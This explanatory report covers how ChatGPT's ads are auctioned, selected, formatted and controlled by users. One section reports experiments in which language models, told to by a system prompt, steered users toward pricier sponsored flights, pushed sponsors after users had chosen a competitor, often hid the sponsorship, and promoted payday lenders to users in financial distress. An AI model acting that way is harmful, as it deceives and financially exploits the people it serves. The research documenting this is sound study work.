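OpenAI tells advertisers that it chooses among eligible ads with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets a maximum bid, the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand impressions. OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

"Relevance-weighted" means the system adjusts each bid for how well the ad fits, so the highest bidder doesn't necessarily win. "Second-price" means the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In the standard textbook form, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score between 0 and 1 and picks the ad with the highest result.

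Suppose a user asks for a quick weeknight dinner, and a cookware shop and a meal-kit company both want the space:

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookware shop | $4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Meal-kit company | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The meal-kit company wins with the lower bid. Its price is the runner-up's score divided by the company's relevance (2.0 ÷ 0.9), or about $2.22. At that bid, it would have tied with the shop. If the company pays by click, it owes this amount only when the user clicks.

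In this kind of auction, an advertiser pays less when its ad is more relevant. If the meal-kit company improved its ad until the relevance score reached 1.0, it would pay $2.00. To win, the cookware shop would have to bid more than $5.40, because $5.40 × 0.5 equals the meal-kit company's score of 2.7. Under the rule OpenAI announced in February, the meal-kit ad would have come first because it was more relevant, however much the shop bid.

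The second-price rule also makes bidding simpler. The meal-kit company's bid affects whether it wins, but not what it pays if it does. If a click is worth $3 to the company, it should bid $3. A lower bid could lose it a click that would have cost $2.22, and a higher bid could make it pay more than the click is worth. This reasoning works best when there is one space to sell, as there is below a ChatGPT response, though a limited budget can complicate it.

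OpenAI has not published its formula for choosing ads, including how it measures relevance, how it weighs relevance against an advertiser's bid, and whether an ad needs a minimum score. It says its system aims to "maximize both advertiser and user value" and selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes". Outcomes presumably include clicks and purchases, so an ad that people tend to click may have an advantage over one that only suits the topic.

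The missing weight could decide who wins. If the system adjusted for relevance more weakly, by using its cube root, the cookware shop would win with a score of about 3.17 to the meal-kit company's 2.90. OpenAI could still accurately call that auction relevance-weighted.

The system must also compare bids per click with bids per thousand impressions. Advertising companies usually do this by multiplying the bid per click by the expected click-through rate. SE Ranking's own ChatGPT ads got 1,263 clicks from about 97,000 impressions, a rate of 1.3 per cent. At that rate, a bid of $3 per click is worth about $39 per thousand impressions. OpenAI has not confirmed that it converts bids this way.

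### A language model that nominates ads

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance" in its *Engineering* news section. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised the process, which has roughly these steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
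2. It searches its stock of ads for close matches. The search is approximate, a common way to save time when there are many items to compare.
3. A language model with additional training interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, control campaign budgets and remove duplicates.
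5. The auction selects an ad and sets the price.
6. A final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

A language model can use earlier messages in a conversation as well as the latest one. Someone might ask for weeknight dinner ideas, mention giving up meat, and then ask what to do with a tin of chickpeas. A search for "chickpeas" might find a grocery ad, while a model that uses the whole conversation could suggest an ad for a vegetarian meal kit.

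EconoTimes reported that an auction tool, not the language model, determines ad placement and price. The summary of Osmundson (2026), *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom model that interprets intent and runs auctions. Both accounts can be true if the model starts the auction but doesn't control the result.

Even so, the model has considerable influence over who can win, because the meal kit company's bid makes no difference if the model doesn't nominate its ad. OpenAI could have trained the model to nominate the most useful ads, the ones most likely to get clicks, or some mixture, but it isn't clear from the published accounts which it chose.

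### From large commitments to pay-per-click

OpenAI first sold ads directly to a small group of advertisers, who reportedly had to commit at least $200,000 and paid by impression. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* described a leaked presentation in which StackAdapt, a company that helps advertisers buy ads, offered a thousand impressions on 27 March for as little as $15. That was a quarter of the launch price, which must have been about $60. At the launch price, $200,000 bought about 3.3 million impressions.

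On 5 May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced a trial version of Ads Manager and cost-per-click bidding. The Next Web reported that a self-service tool opened on 15 April, but OpenAI's announcement is better evidence for the date of the wider release. Advertisers could also buy through agency groups such as Omnicom and WPP, or technology companies such as Adobe and Criteo.

An advertiser that pays by impression owes money even if nobody notices its ad. If it pays by click, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad that users ignore, so OpenAI has a reason to choose ads that interest them. But people also click out of curiosity. SE Ranking got 1,263 clicks but "very few sign-ups", and it stopped advertising.

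OpenAI later let advertisers aim for conversions. In one version, its system looks for users likely to buy or register, but the advertiser still pays for clicks. Vadym Hryshchenko, who works on SE Ranking's ads, said he would start with this option if he were launching his June campaign again. The option wasn't generally available then.

OpenAI also opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers in September, Hale reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). In November it added Magnite and PubMatic, whose software connects advertisers with places to show ads. Advertisers can set budgets, enter bids and upload ads through either company, but OpenAI still selects and places the ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

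The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with these deals who said they were meant to fill empty space. Empty space suggests that some auctions had no suitable bidder, and others may have had only one. In a second-price auction with one bidder, there is no runner-up to set the price, so the winner pays the seller's minimum price. More bidders would help OpenAI fill the space and could also raise prices where it already had an ad to show.

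### Whether ads can affect the answers

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs the ad system separately from the chat model, using different services, models and code. According to OpenAI, advertisers can't shape, rank or alter responses, and by default ChatGPT can't see the ads shown to a user. In Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), OpenAI's Awan also told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

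When personalization is on, however, the ad system can use ChatGPT's answers as well as the user's messages to choose ads. If ChatGPT recommends a cast-iron pan, an ad for pans might appear below the answer. The user could easily suspect that the advertiser had paid for the recommendation, even though the ad was chosen in response to it.

In April, AI Beat (2026) reported outside evidence from a technical analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a web browser. Ads arrived as separate objects in the same stream as the text of the answer. This is consistent with OpenAI's description, but the browser receives only finished text and ads, so the data can't show what information the chat model had while writing.

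Users can make an exception to the separation by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" in an ad's menu. OpenAI then shares that ad with the chat model so the model can answer questions about it. ChatGPT can also use the exchange in later chats if the user lets it refer to their chat history. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence these answers either.

If the separation works as described, a meal-kit company's bid can affect which ad appears below the recipes, but the company can't pay for a mention among them. Its ad also wouldn't lead ChatGPT to praise the kit in the answer.

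The separation doesn't prevent advertising income from affecting how OpenAI designs ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI could test two versions, neither of which has access to the ads. The first only gives the user a dinner recipe. The second also offers to help choose ingredients and equipment, which leads to more shopping conversations and more ad income. If OpenAI released the second version because it earned more, advertising would have changed ChatGPT's answers without any advertiser's involvement.

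There is no public evidence that OpenAI has made a decision like this. But keeping the computer systems separate doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI controls both and benefits from the ad income. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research company Gartner, described this conflict to Digiday as a "dual-alignment problem" in which an advice system has to serve both user trust and advertising.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. This brings sponsored replies closer to ChatGPT's own. OpenAI says an advertiser sees only the messages that a user sends it directly, which partly answers the privacy question raised by the January mock-up.

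A good outside test would track how often ChatGPT recommends companies before and after they start advertising, and compare any change with that of similar companies that don't advertise. A change among advertisers alone would be a warning sign that ads influence recommendations, though the cause could also be a new product or more press coverage at the same time as the ads.

Such a test could miss a change that favoured shopping in general. Finding out whether ad income had led to that change would require OpenAI's internal targets and experiment results, which outsiders can't see.

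OpenAI has been developing trials with the measurement companies DoubleVerify and IAS, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The trials would assess whether conversations suit advertisers' brands, not whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers.

The SE Ranking study offers a little evidence in OpenAI's favour. Deda found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63 per cent of the answers with ads, and named the brand in 4.44 per cent. If advertisers were buying mentions on a large scale, these rates would probably be much higher. But Deda didn't have rates for the same companies from before they advertised, so the figures can't rule out a smaller effect.

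### Experiments with sponsored answers

Researchers have shown that language models readily favour a sponsor when told to. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They put the sponsorship in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user writes anything.

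In one experiment, each model acted as a travel assistant for a booking site with sponsorship agreements. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and had two flights with similar schedules to choose from, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, with rates for individual models from 17 to 81 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 61 per cent and GPT-4o in 45 per cent.

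Some models promoted a sponsor even when the user had already chosen a competitor. When users asked to book the cheaper airline, GPT-4o brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 per cent of trials. In 71 per cent of those replies, it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The worst results came when users described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 of their trials, and the other models did so in 95.8 per cent. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for company names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against a lender could count as a promotion. Their check of 30 replies suggested that this had little effect.

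The exact rates for flights are less certain. The team used another language model to judge the replies and found that small mistakes in their first set-up could shift a result by tens of percentage points. They also measured 45 per cent for GPT-4o, well below the roughly 71 per cent implied by the original study. They thought OpenAI had probably changed the model since then.

Users could largely avoid the expensive flights by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which puts the two prices side by side. With that request, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent among the downloadable models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. But someone in financial trouble who is offered a payday loan may not know to ask for a table.

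The researchers tested the models outside the ChatGPT app and gave them an instruction that OpenAI says it keeps out of ChatGPT, so these experiments don't show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. OpenAI also bars ads from conversations about serious financial hardship. The results do show why the separation matters, because an operator could abandon it by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, without retraining the model, and many users would get no clear sign of the change.

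### How often ads appear and how well they fit

On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts from the US through ChatGPT, with about 2,500 in each of 20 subject categories. Ads appeared below 12,974 answers, or 25.94 per cent, with only one ad per answer. In an earlier SE Ranking study, Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, showed ads for 29.45 per cent of the same prompts.

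The two services differed much more on health. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69 per cent of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64 per cent in AI Mode. In News & Politics, the rates were 28.76 per cent for ChatGPT and 6.8 per cent for AI Mode.

These rates can't show that OpenAI broke its placement rules, because its rules for health depend on what the user discloses, not only on the subject. SE Ranking sorted its prompts by subject and chose them for their commercial purpose, so its "healthcare" category could include both someone comparing electric toothbrushes and someone frightened by a diagnosis. Deda noted that she measured how often ads appeared, not the policy decisions behind them.

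The category name is even more misleading for politics, because many of the News & Politics prompts were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, which have little to do with political persuasion. To find a breach, researchers would need examples of ads below conversations where OpenAI's policy bars them, such as a user's account of a parent's illness or a request for campaign material.

Deda's team used embeddings to measure how similar each ad was to its prompt and answer. They then shuffled the ads among the prompts to see what similarity scores chance would produce. For 14.35 per cent of impressions, or roughly 1,860, the real ad was no closer to its prompt than a randomly chosen one would typically be.

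Mismatches were concentrated in a few categories. The mismatch rate was 2.6 per cent for pets, 4 per cent for travel and 5 per cent for healthcare, but 51.1 per cent for relationships and 54.2 per cent for News & Politics. A prompt about the best dating apps for a serious relationship brought up an ad for Quince, which sells clothes and jewellery. Someone asking about a subscription to the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, could see an ad for a Texas electricity company.

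OpenAI doesn't accept ads for dating apps, so the ad system had no directly relevant product to advertise in the first example. Deda suggested that the system might place ads in loosely related conversations when there aren't enough good matches for an advertiser, but she couldn't confirm this. The most frequent advertiser in News & Politics was Stannp, which sends marketing by post. The system may have matched the words "mail" and "subscription" to Stannp's business, even though people looking for a newspaper don't need a direct-mail company.

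Some ads that looked mismatched may have been based on the user's past chats, which OpenAI's system can also use when personalization is on. The researchers compared each ad only with a single prompt and its answer. An ad for running shoes below a question about newspapers would look random even if the user had spent the previous day planning for a marathon. Deda did not describe the accounts her team used, so it is unclear how much this affected the result. She also found the opposite problem in manual checks, where some ads passed the similarity test but didn't seem useful.

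The overall rate of 25.94 per cent also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* found ads in 72 per cent of responses to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". Garg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* that on 26 May ads appeared in 47.7 per cent of the US responses tracked by his company, Writesonic. The day before, hardly any of the responses it tracked worldwide had ads. Users' interests don't change that much overnight, so OpenAI had probably changed which accounts or prompts could receive ads.

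SE Ranking has a commercial interest in the subject because companies are more likely to pay for its ad-tracking service if they think ads are common and competitors are buying them. It promotes the service in the study and uses the study's figures to advertise it in *ChatGPT ads tracker*. Deda published her method in some detail, along with the disappointing results of SE Ranking's own campaign, but other researchers would need the prompts and account settings to check her rates.

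## What an ad looks like and where it appears

At launch, OpenAI required the winning ad to appear below the finished response, look separate from it and be labeled as sponsored. OpenAI still labels ads and keeps them separate from answers. But since July some responses have had ads from two or more companies, and since the autumn some ads have appeared before a response was finished.

In the launch post, OpenAI illustrated the format with a grocery ad. A sponsored listing for an enchilada kit from a shop called Heirloom Groceries, with its price and cooking time, appears below ChatGPT's tips for planning a potluck. The illustration includes a note that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private. In a similar example in the text of the post, someone researching recipes sees ads for meal kits or grocery delivery.

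According to OpenAI's current guide for advertisers, each ad has the company's name and logo, a headline, a description, at least one image and a link to a landing page. The headline can have up to 50 characters and the description up to 100, though OpenAI recommends less than half that length. A meal-kit company might use "Dinner kits from $9" as its headline and "Vegetarian recipes ready in 20 minutes" as its description. Each ad also has a menu with options such as hiding the ad.

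The early help article put ads "below the end of a response", according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI's public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*, so a reader gets the whole answer before reaching the ad. In the March test of 500 questions that Search Engine Land described, every ad appeared at the bottom of the response, as a button linking to a website. This position is more prominent than the foot of a web page, because users decide what to ask next when they reach the end of a response. If ChatGPT answers in one line, an ad card with a photo can be larger than the answer.

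### One ad unit per response

In its help article, OpenAI still tells users that they will see one ad unit below a response. The consultancy Generation Digital summarised the rule as "one ad unit at a time" while the test was still confined to the US. OpenAI's launch post set no limit on the number of ads, and its promise to show the most relevant one "first" left room for a second.

An ad unit is a block that can hold more than one ad. If a meal-kit company's card appears alone below a recipe, the user sees one ad in one ad unit. If a cookware shop's card appears beside it in the same block, the user sees two ads from two advertisers, still in one ad unit. OpenAI can therefore show more ads without breaking the rule as written.

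In the first months, users usually saw just one ad. TechWyse's *OpenAI Tests Multi-Advertiser ChatGPT Ad Units* reported that OpenAI had been selecting the single most relevant advertiser, and MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* described single-advertiser placements as the general pattern until June. But Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Showing Two Ads In Footer Of Results* (2026) mentioned occasional pairs of ads from the same company.

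The limit applies to each response, so a long conversation can contain several ads. The Keyword noted that the woman who asked for résumé advice while logged out in April saw two in one conversation.

### Where ChatGPT showed no ads at launch

The February help article listed four situations in which ChatGPT would not show ads. TechInformed reported all four at the time, and VPNCentral later found the same list and OpenAI's promise to share updates if it changed.

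| No ads in February | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| In Temporary Chats | Still no ads |
| When a user is logged out | Ads since April, if they suit all audiences |
| After ChatGPT generates an image | Ads can appear during generation, then disappear |
| In the ChatGPT Atlas browser | Unclear |

By late October, OpenAI no longer mentioned Atlas in the help article. The browser's users have therefore lost a written assurance that it doesn't show ads, though the change doesn't prove that it now does.

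### Several advertisers in one unit

In early June, OpenAI told advertisers by email that it was starting an early test of "multi-advertiser placements" on a small subset of ads. These would show several relevant ads "together within a single placement", priced through a second-price auction, according to the email quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI to expand ChatGPT ads to new markets & test multi-advertiser placements* reported that OpenAI aimed to help users discover products and give advertisers more chances to reach likely buyers.

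The format can show two or more ads in a response that would have had one, without adding ad units. The Keyword wrote that it would create more space for advertisers without increasing the number of ads a user sees, which is true only if each unit counts as one ad. The Keyword also noted that OpenAI's documentation allowed a single unit to hold items from one advertiser or several.

In July, Brodie Clark posted screenshots on X of responses with ads from two companies at the bottom, and Search Engine Roundtable reproduced them. Clark called this "more than one ad unit", although OpenAI had described a single placement. Most readers would probably also count two ads.

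*ChatGPT is putting competing brands in the same answer* (Froggatt, 2026) estimates how many of the ChatGPT responses with ads had several advertisers. It uses data from the search analytics company Adthena on almost 3 million ChatGPT responses in more than 20 countries between 15 and 29 July. The share peaked at 3 to 4 per cent around 18 to 21 July and then settled near 2 per cent. Of the responses with several advertisers, almost all had two, 2.3 per cent had three, and fewer than one in a thousand had four or more. These responses appeared only in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

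Froggatt put the rate before mid-July at under 0.5 per cent, but the stated period began on 15 July, so that figure has less support than the later ones. Adthena also sells a service that tracks competitors' ads, which gives it a reason to make the format sound important.

SE Ranking's data is hard to reconcile with Adthena's. On 23 July, SE Ranking found only one ad in each of nearly 13,000 US answers that had ads. At Adthena's US rate of 2.18 per cent, about 280 of those answers would have had several advertisers. OpenAI may have left SE Ranking's accounts out of the test, or the two companies may have counted ads differently.

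Financial companies shared ad units most often in all five countries. Two loan offers side by side could help a user who would otherwise have seen only one, but the comparison would leave out a cheaper lender that doesn't advertise.

It isn't clear whether the test continued. By late October, OpenAI's help article described one ad unit with "one or multiple images" and no longer mentioned several advertisers.

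### Ads while ChatGPT makes an image

On 5 October, OpenAI announced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's illustration of the format shows two phone screens with grocery ads, each with product photos and a "Learn more" button. *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that the test would run in the US.

While waiting for ChatGPT to create an image, a user may see an ad with several pictures from one advertiser. Selecting the ad opens the advertiser's link. The ad disappears when the image is ready. OpenAI says the ad is clearly labelled and separate from the image. The format was live by 10 November, when *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced it, including the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image."

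This fits the limit of one ad, since all the pictures come from the same advertiser, but it doesn't fit the launch rule on position, because there is no finished response for the ad to sit below. A user can read a text answer and ignore the ad under it, but someone waiting for a picture has little else to look at. The heading matters more than an ordinary label would, because that person could briefly mistake a product photo for the result.

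OpenAI's February exclusion applied after ChatGPT had generated an image, so an ad that disappears at that point arguably fits the wording. But most people who read the exclusion would have expected no ads when they asked for an image. OpenAI had promised to keep ads at the bottom of the answer only "to start".

Free users may find these ads particularly hard to avoid. Ads-Free can also remove image generation, so Plus may be their cheapest way to make images without ads.

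Juozas Kaziukėnas, who told Schwartz about the format, saw an ad for pet food and complained that his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food". One complaint doesn't show how often ads are unrelated to the conversation, and an earlier chat may have influenced the choice of ad. Image requests may be harder to match with relevant ads than questions are, because a request for a watercolour of a lighthouse, for example, doesn't clearly indicate that the person wants to buy anything.

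### Wider ads and more pictures

At the end of October, OpenAI began introducing a standard ad that takes up more of the conversation's width on desktop. The change applied automatically to existing campaigns, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*. OpenAI also made ads with several images available to all advertisers as a beta.

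An October version of OpenAI's guide for advertisers listed one image per ad. The newer version has three layouts:

- A compact ad has a small square image beside the text.
- A hero ad has a wide image above the text.
- A carousel has four to six square images that users can swipe through.

A carousel ad has several pictures but only one headline, one description and one landing page. OpenAI treats ads based on a shop's catalogue separately. These can show one product or a row of several, all from the same advertiser.

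| Format | Below the finished response? | One ad? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch format | Yes | Usually |
| Several advertisers together | Yes | No, two or more ads in one unit |
| Visual ad during image generation | No, it appears before the image is ready | Yes, with several images |
| Wider card | Yes | Yes |
| Image carousel | Yes | Yes, with four to six images |
| Product carousel | Yes | One advertiser, but several products |

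OpenAI's promises to users cover the ad's label, its separation from the answer and the number of ad units, but not their size. A hero ad or a carousel can take up much more of a phone screen than a compact ad and still count as one unit.

### How position and labels affect readers

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an ad in a chatbot's response. They matched each of 258 conversations with a short text ad and placed the ad before the response, early in it, late in it or after it. The question, the answer and the advertised product stayed the same. They tested each version with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored.

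Participants compared two versions at a time and answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly, which ad they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They could also choose a tie. Four positions make six pairs, so the 258 conversations produced 1,548 comparisons with labels and 1,548 without, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

The researchers used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. The paper's main text gives the overall scores for three positions, and subtracting those from 1 gives the score for the early position.

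| Position of the ad | Score with a label | Score without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Early in the response | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Late in the response | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the response | 0.364 | 0.281 |

When the ad was labelled, people preferred it after the response. Based on the scores and leaving out ties, they would choose that position over a late one about 59 per cent of the time (0.364 ÷ 0.616), and over one before the response about 67 per cent of the time. The position after the response also had the highest score for likely clicks, 0.369. On this evidence, OpenAI gives up little by keeping labelled ads at the bottom, because that position suits both readers and advertisers.

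When the ad had no label, people preferred it late in the response but were more likely to click it at the end. An unlabelled ad inside an answer can read like part of the advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites research in which people often failed to notice such ads. Readers may therefore prefer a version partly because they haven't recognised the ad in it, so their preference is a poor reason to drop the label.

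Unlike ChatGPT's ads, the ads in the experiment were passages of text added to the response, without a picture or a separate card. Their median length was 25 words, about as many as fit into the 150 characters OpenAI allows for a headline and description together. Ai and colleagues also asked people which ad they would click if they had to choose one, whereas most people using ChatGPT can ignore the ad. The results support putting a labelled ad last, but they can't show how people react to a large photo, two competing advertisers or an ad that fills the wait for an image.

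The team also asked eight AI models to judge the same pairs. Most of the models favoured the position after the response whether or not the ad had a label, and some favoured it much more strongly than people did. For labelled ads, Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position a score of 0.846, compared with 0.364 from people. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Testing ad layouts on AI models instead of people could therefore badly mislead a company.

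### Ads in Copilot and Google Search

Microsoft and Google also label their ads, but they place or introduce them differently. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official descriptions as of May 2026.

Microsoft puts ads below the response in its Copilot assistant, as OpenAI did at launch. Copilot introduces each ad with an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. This can help a user understand why the ad is there, but it also links the ad more closely to the assistant's advice. ChatGPT discusses an ad only if the user asks it to.

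Google has more places for ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, than OpenAI has in ChatGPT. Ads can appear above or below a summary and, in some countries, within it. At launch, ChatGPT showed ads only after the answer. It now also shows them while generating images, so an ad can come before the result, as it can on Google.

OpenAI may bring ads closer to the conversation. In AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's Asad Awan said the company wanted to make ads "very native", both in how users experience them and in how the system ranks them. He didn't describe a layout in that answer, but one possibility is an introduction like Microsoft's. OpenAI forbids advertisers to imitate ChatGPT's voice, but that rule doesn't restrict OpenAI's own ad formats.

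## What users can do about the ads they see

A user who dislikes an ad can respond to it through its menu, or use Settings to limit the information OpenAI uses to choose later ads. Removing ads from the account requires Ads-Free or a paid plan without ads.

### The menu on each ad

Three dots on the ad open a menu with the options "Hide ad", "Report ad", "About this ad" and "Ask ChatGPT".

"Hide ad" dismisses one ad, so someone who hides an ad for a meal kit could still see one for cookware below the next response. While personalization is on, OpenAI can consider hidden ads when it chooses later ones. It hasn't explained whether hiding a meal-kit ad counts against that ad, that company or meal kits in general. When personalization is off, OpenAI promises not to use ad history, so hiding an ad should have no effect on later choices.

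"Report ad" is for ads that seem misleading, unsafe or inappropriate, or that break OpenAI's rules. It hides the ad and sends it to OpenAI's team for review, which can lead to limits on the ad or the advertiser. OpenAI doesn't mention reviewing ads that users only hide, so reporting is the better choice for a suspected scam. It is probably also the better choice when a harmless ad appears in the wrong place, such as below a message about a parent's illness.

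"About this ad" shows why an ad appeared, which may help the user decide which setting to change. Turning off the use of past chats should help if the ad was based on an old chat. If it was based on the question the user just asked, the only way to prevent similar ads is to remove ads altogether.

"Ask ChatGPT" lets a user ask about an ad, for instance whether a meal kit is good value. The exchange becomes part of a conversation that later chats can draw on if "reference chat history" is on. The ad system can also use past chats if the user's ad settings allow it, so a sceptical question about a meal kit could lead to more food ads. Viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. To get an opinion without later chats or ads drawing on the exchange, a user could describe the product in a Temporary Chat instead.

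### The settings

The other controls are under "Ads controls" in Settings. OpenAI offers them only to Free and Go users where ads are available or coming soon. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) showed an early version the day after the launch, with separate tabs for "History" and "Interests". OpenAI now calls the interests "topics".

| Setting | What it does | What it doesn't do |
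|---|---|---|
| History and topics | Lists the ads a user has viewed or interacted with, and the topics OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant | Change which ads appear |
| Delete ads data | Clears the history and topics | Delete chats or memories, or erase the ads data from OpenAI's servers at once |
| Personalize ads | When off, stops OpenAI from choosing ads based on other chats, ad history or topics | Stop ads based on the current chat |
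| Past chats and memory | When off, stops OpenAI from using past chats and memories to choose ads | Stop OpenAI from using ad history and topics, or turn off ChatGPT's own memory |

A user who turns off only "Past chats and memory" still gets personalized ads, because OpenAI can use the ads they have clicked or hidden. Turning off "Personalize ads" stops OpenAI from using either this ad history or past chats and memory to personalize ads.

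Memory might also affect ads indirectly, because OpenAI can use ChatGPT's answers to choose ads when personalization is on. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and suggests a lentil curry. The ad system could then pick an ad for a vegetarian meal kit because of the curry, even if the user has stopped it from using memories directly. OpenAI hasn't said whether it prevents this. Users who want to avoid it would be safer turning off "Personalize ads" or ChatGPT's memory.

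OpenAI has not publicly answered Senator Markey's question about whether a sensitive chat could influence later ads. Users worried about an old conversation can delete it or turn off "Past chats and memory".

### One user's three steps

Nadia, a hypothetical user in Ohio on ChatGPT's Free plan, has ad personalization and memory turned on. Last month she told ChatGPT that she was giving up meat, and yesterday she clicked an ad for pans. Tonight she asks for a quick dinner and sees an ad for a vegetarian meal kit. She hides the ad, turns off "Personalize ads" and then deletes her ads data.

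| Nadia's step | What OpenAI can still use to choose her ads | What OpenAI still has |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the ad | Current chat, general location, language, past chats, memories, ad history and topics, including the hidden ad | All of this information |
| Turns off "Personalize ads" | Current chat, general location and language | Her chats, memories, ad history and topics |
| Deletes her ads data | Current chat, general location and language | Her chats and memories, and the deleted ads data for up to 30 days |

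After the first step, she could still see a similar ad the next day. The second step has the biggest effect on which ads she sees, but she can still get a meal-kit ad if she asks for another dinner recipe. That ad should be for a vegetarian kit only by chance or if her diet comes up in that chat.

The third step, deleting her ads data, doesn't further limit how OpenAI chooses her ads while personalization is off. If she turns personalization back on, her old ad history will no longer affect which ads she sees. Her remark about giving up meat could affect them again, because deleting ads data doesn't delete her chats or memories. To remove the remark, she would have to delete that chat and any memory ChatGPT saved from it.

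If Nadia had deleted her ads data but left personalization on, OpenAI could have started a new ad history with the next ad she saw. It could also have kept using her past chats.

When a user deletes their ads data, OpenAI stops using it to show ads, though it may take up to 30 days to remove the data from its servers. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) sets the same 30-day limit for deleted personal data in general, but lets the company keep it longer for legal, security and fraud-prevention reasons.

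### Why Europe started without personalized ads

OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so a new user there starts in roughly the same position as Nadia after she turned off personalization.

OpenAI has not published a reason. The most likely one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data to target ads. Possible bases include the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interests". A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask users first, but its use of their data is open to legal challenge. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI had chosen consent for personalized ads.

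Meta eventually had to rely on consent for targeted ads, as Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounted. It first argued that the ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then tried legitimate interests, which also failed.

OpenAI needs Europeans' consent before personalizing their ads, but that doesn't explain why it didn't ask for it from the first day. It may have wanted more time to build the consent process or talk to regulators. OpenAI declined to comment to Digiday.

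Europeans who refuse personalization will still see ads. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI chooses these "generic ads" using the current chat, location, time of day and device type. It relies on legitimate interests to show generic ads and measure how ads perform, so it doesn't ask for consent to either. Users have a right to object to processing on this basis. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the same limited selection for users whom OpenAI has not yet asked about personalization.

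Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people who don't want OpenAI to use their data for any ads might feel pressured to pay for a plan without ads. Free users can also avoid ads without paying by choosing Ads-Free.

### What advertisers receive

At launch, advertisers got only the total number of views and clicks for their ads. A meal-kit company might learn that its ad had been clicked 500 times, but not who had clicked it. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address.

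This promise covers what OpenAI gives advertisers, not what they learn when someone visits their websites. When a user clicks an ad, the advertiser's website receives their IP address, as any website does. The advertiser may also be able to guess what the user was discussing. If it runs a separate ad for people giving up meat that links to its own page, most visitors to that page probably came from conversations about that subject.

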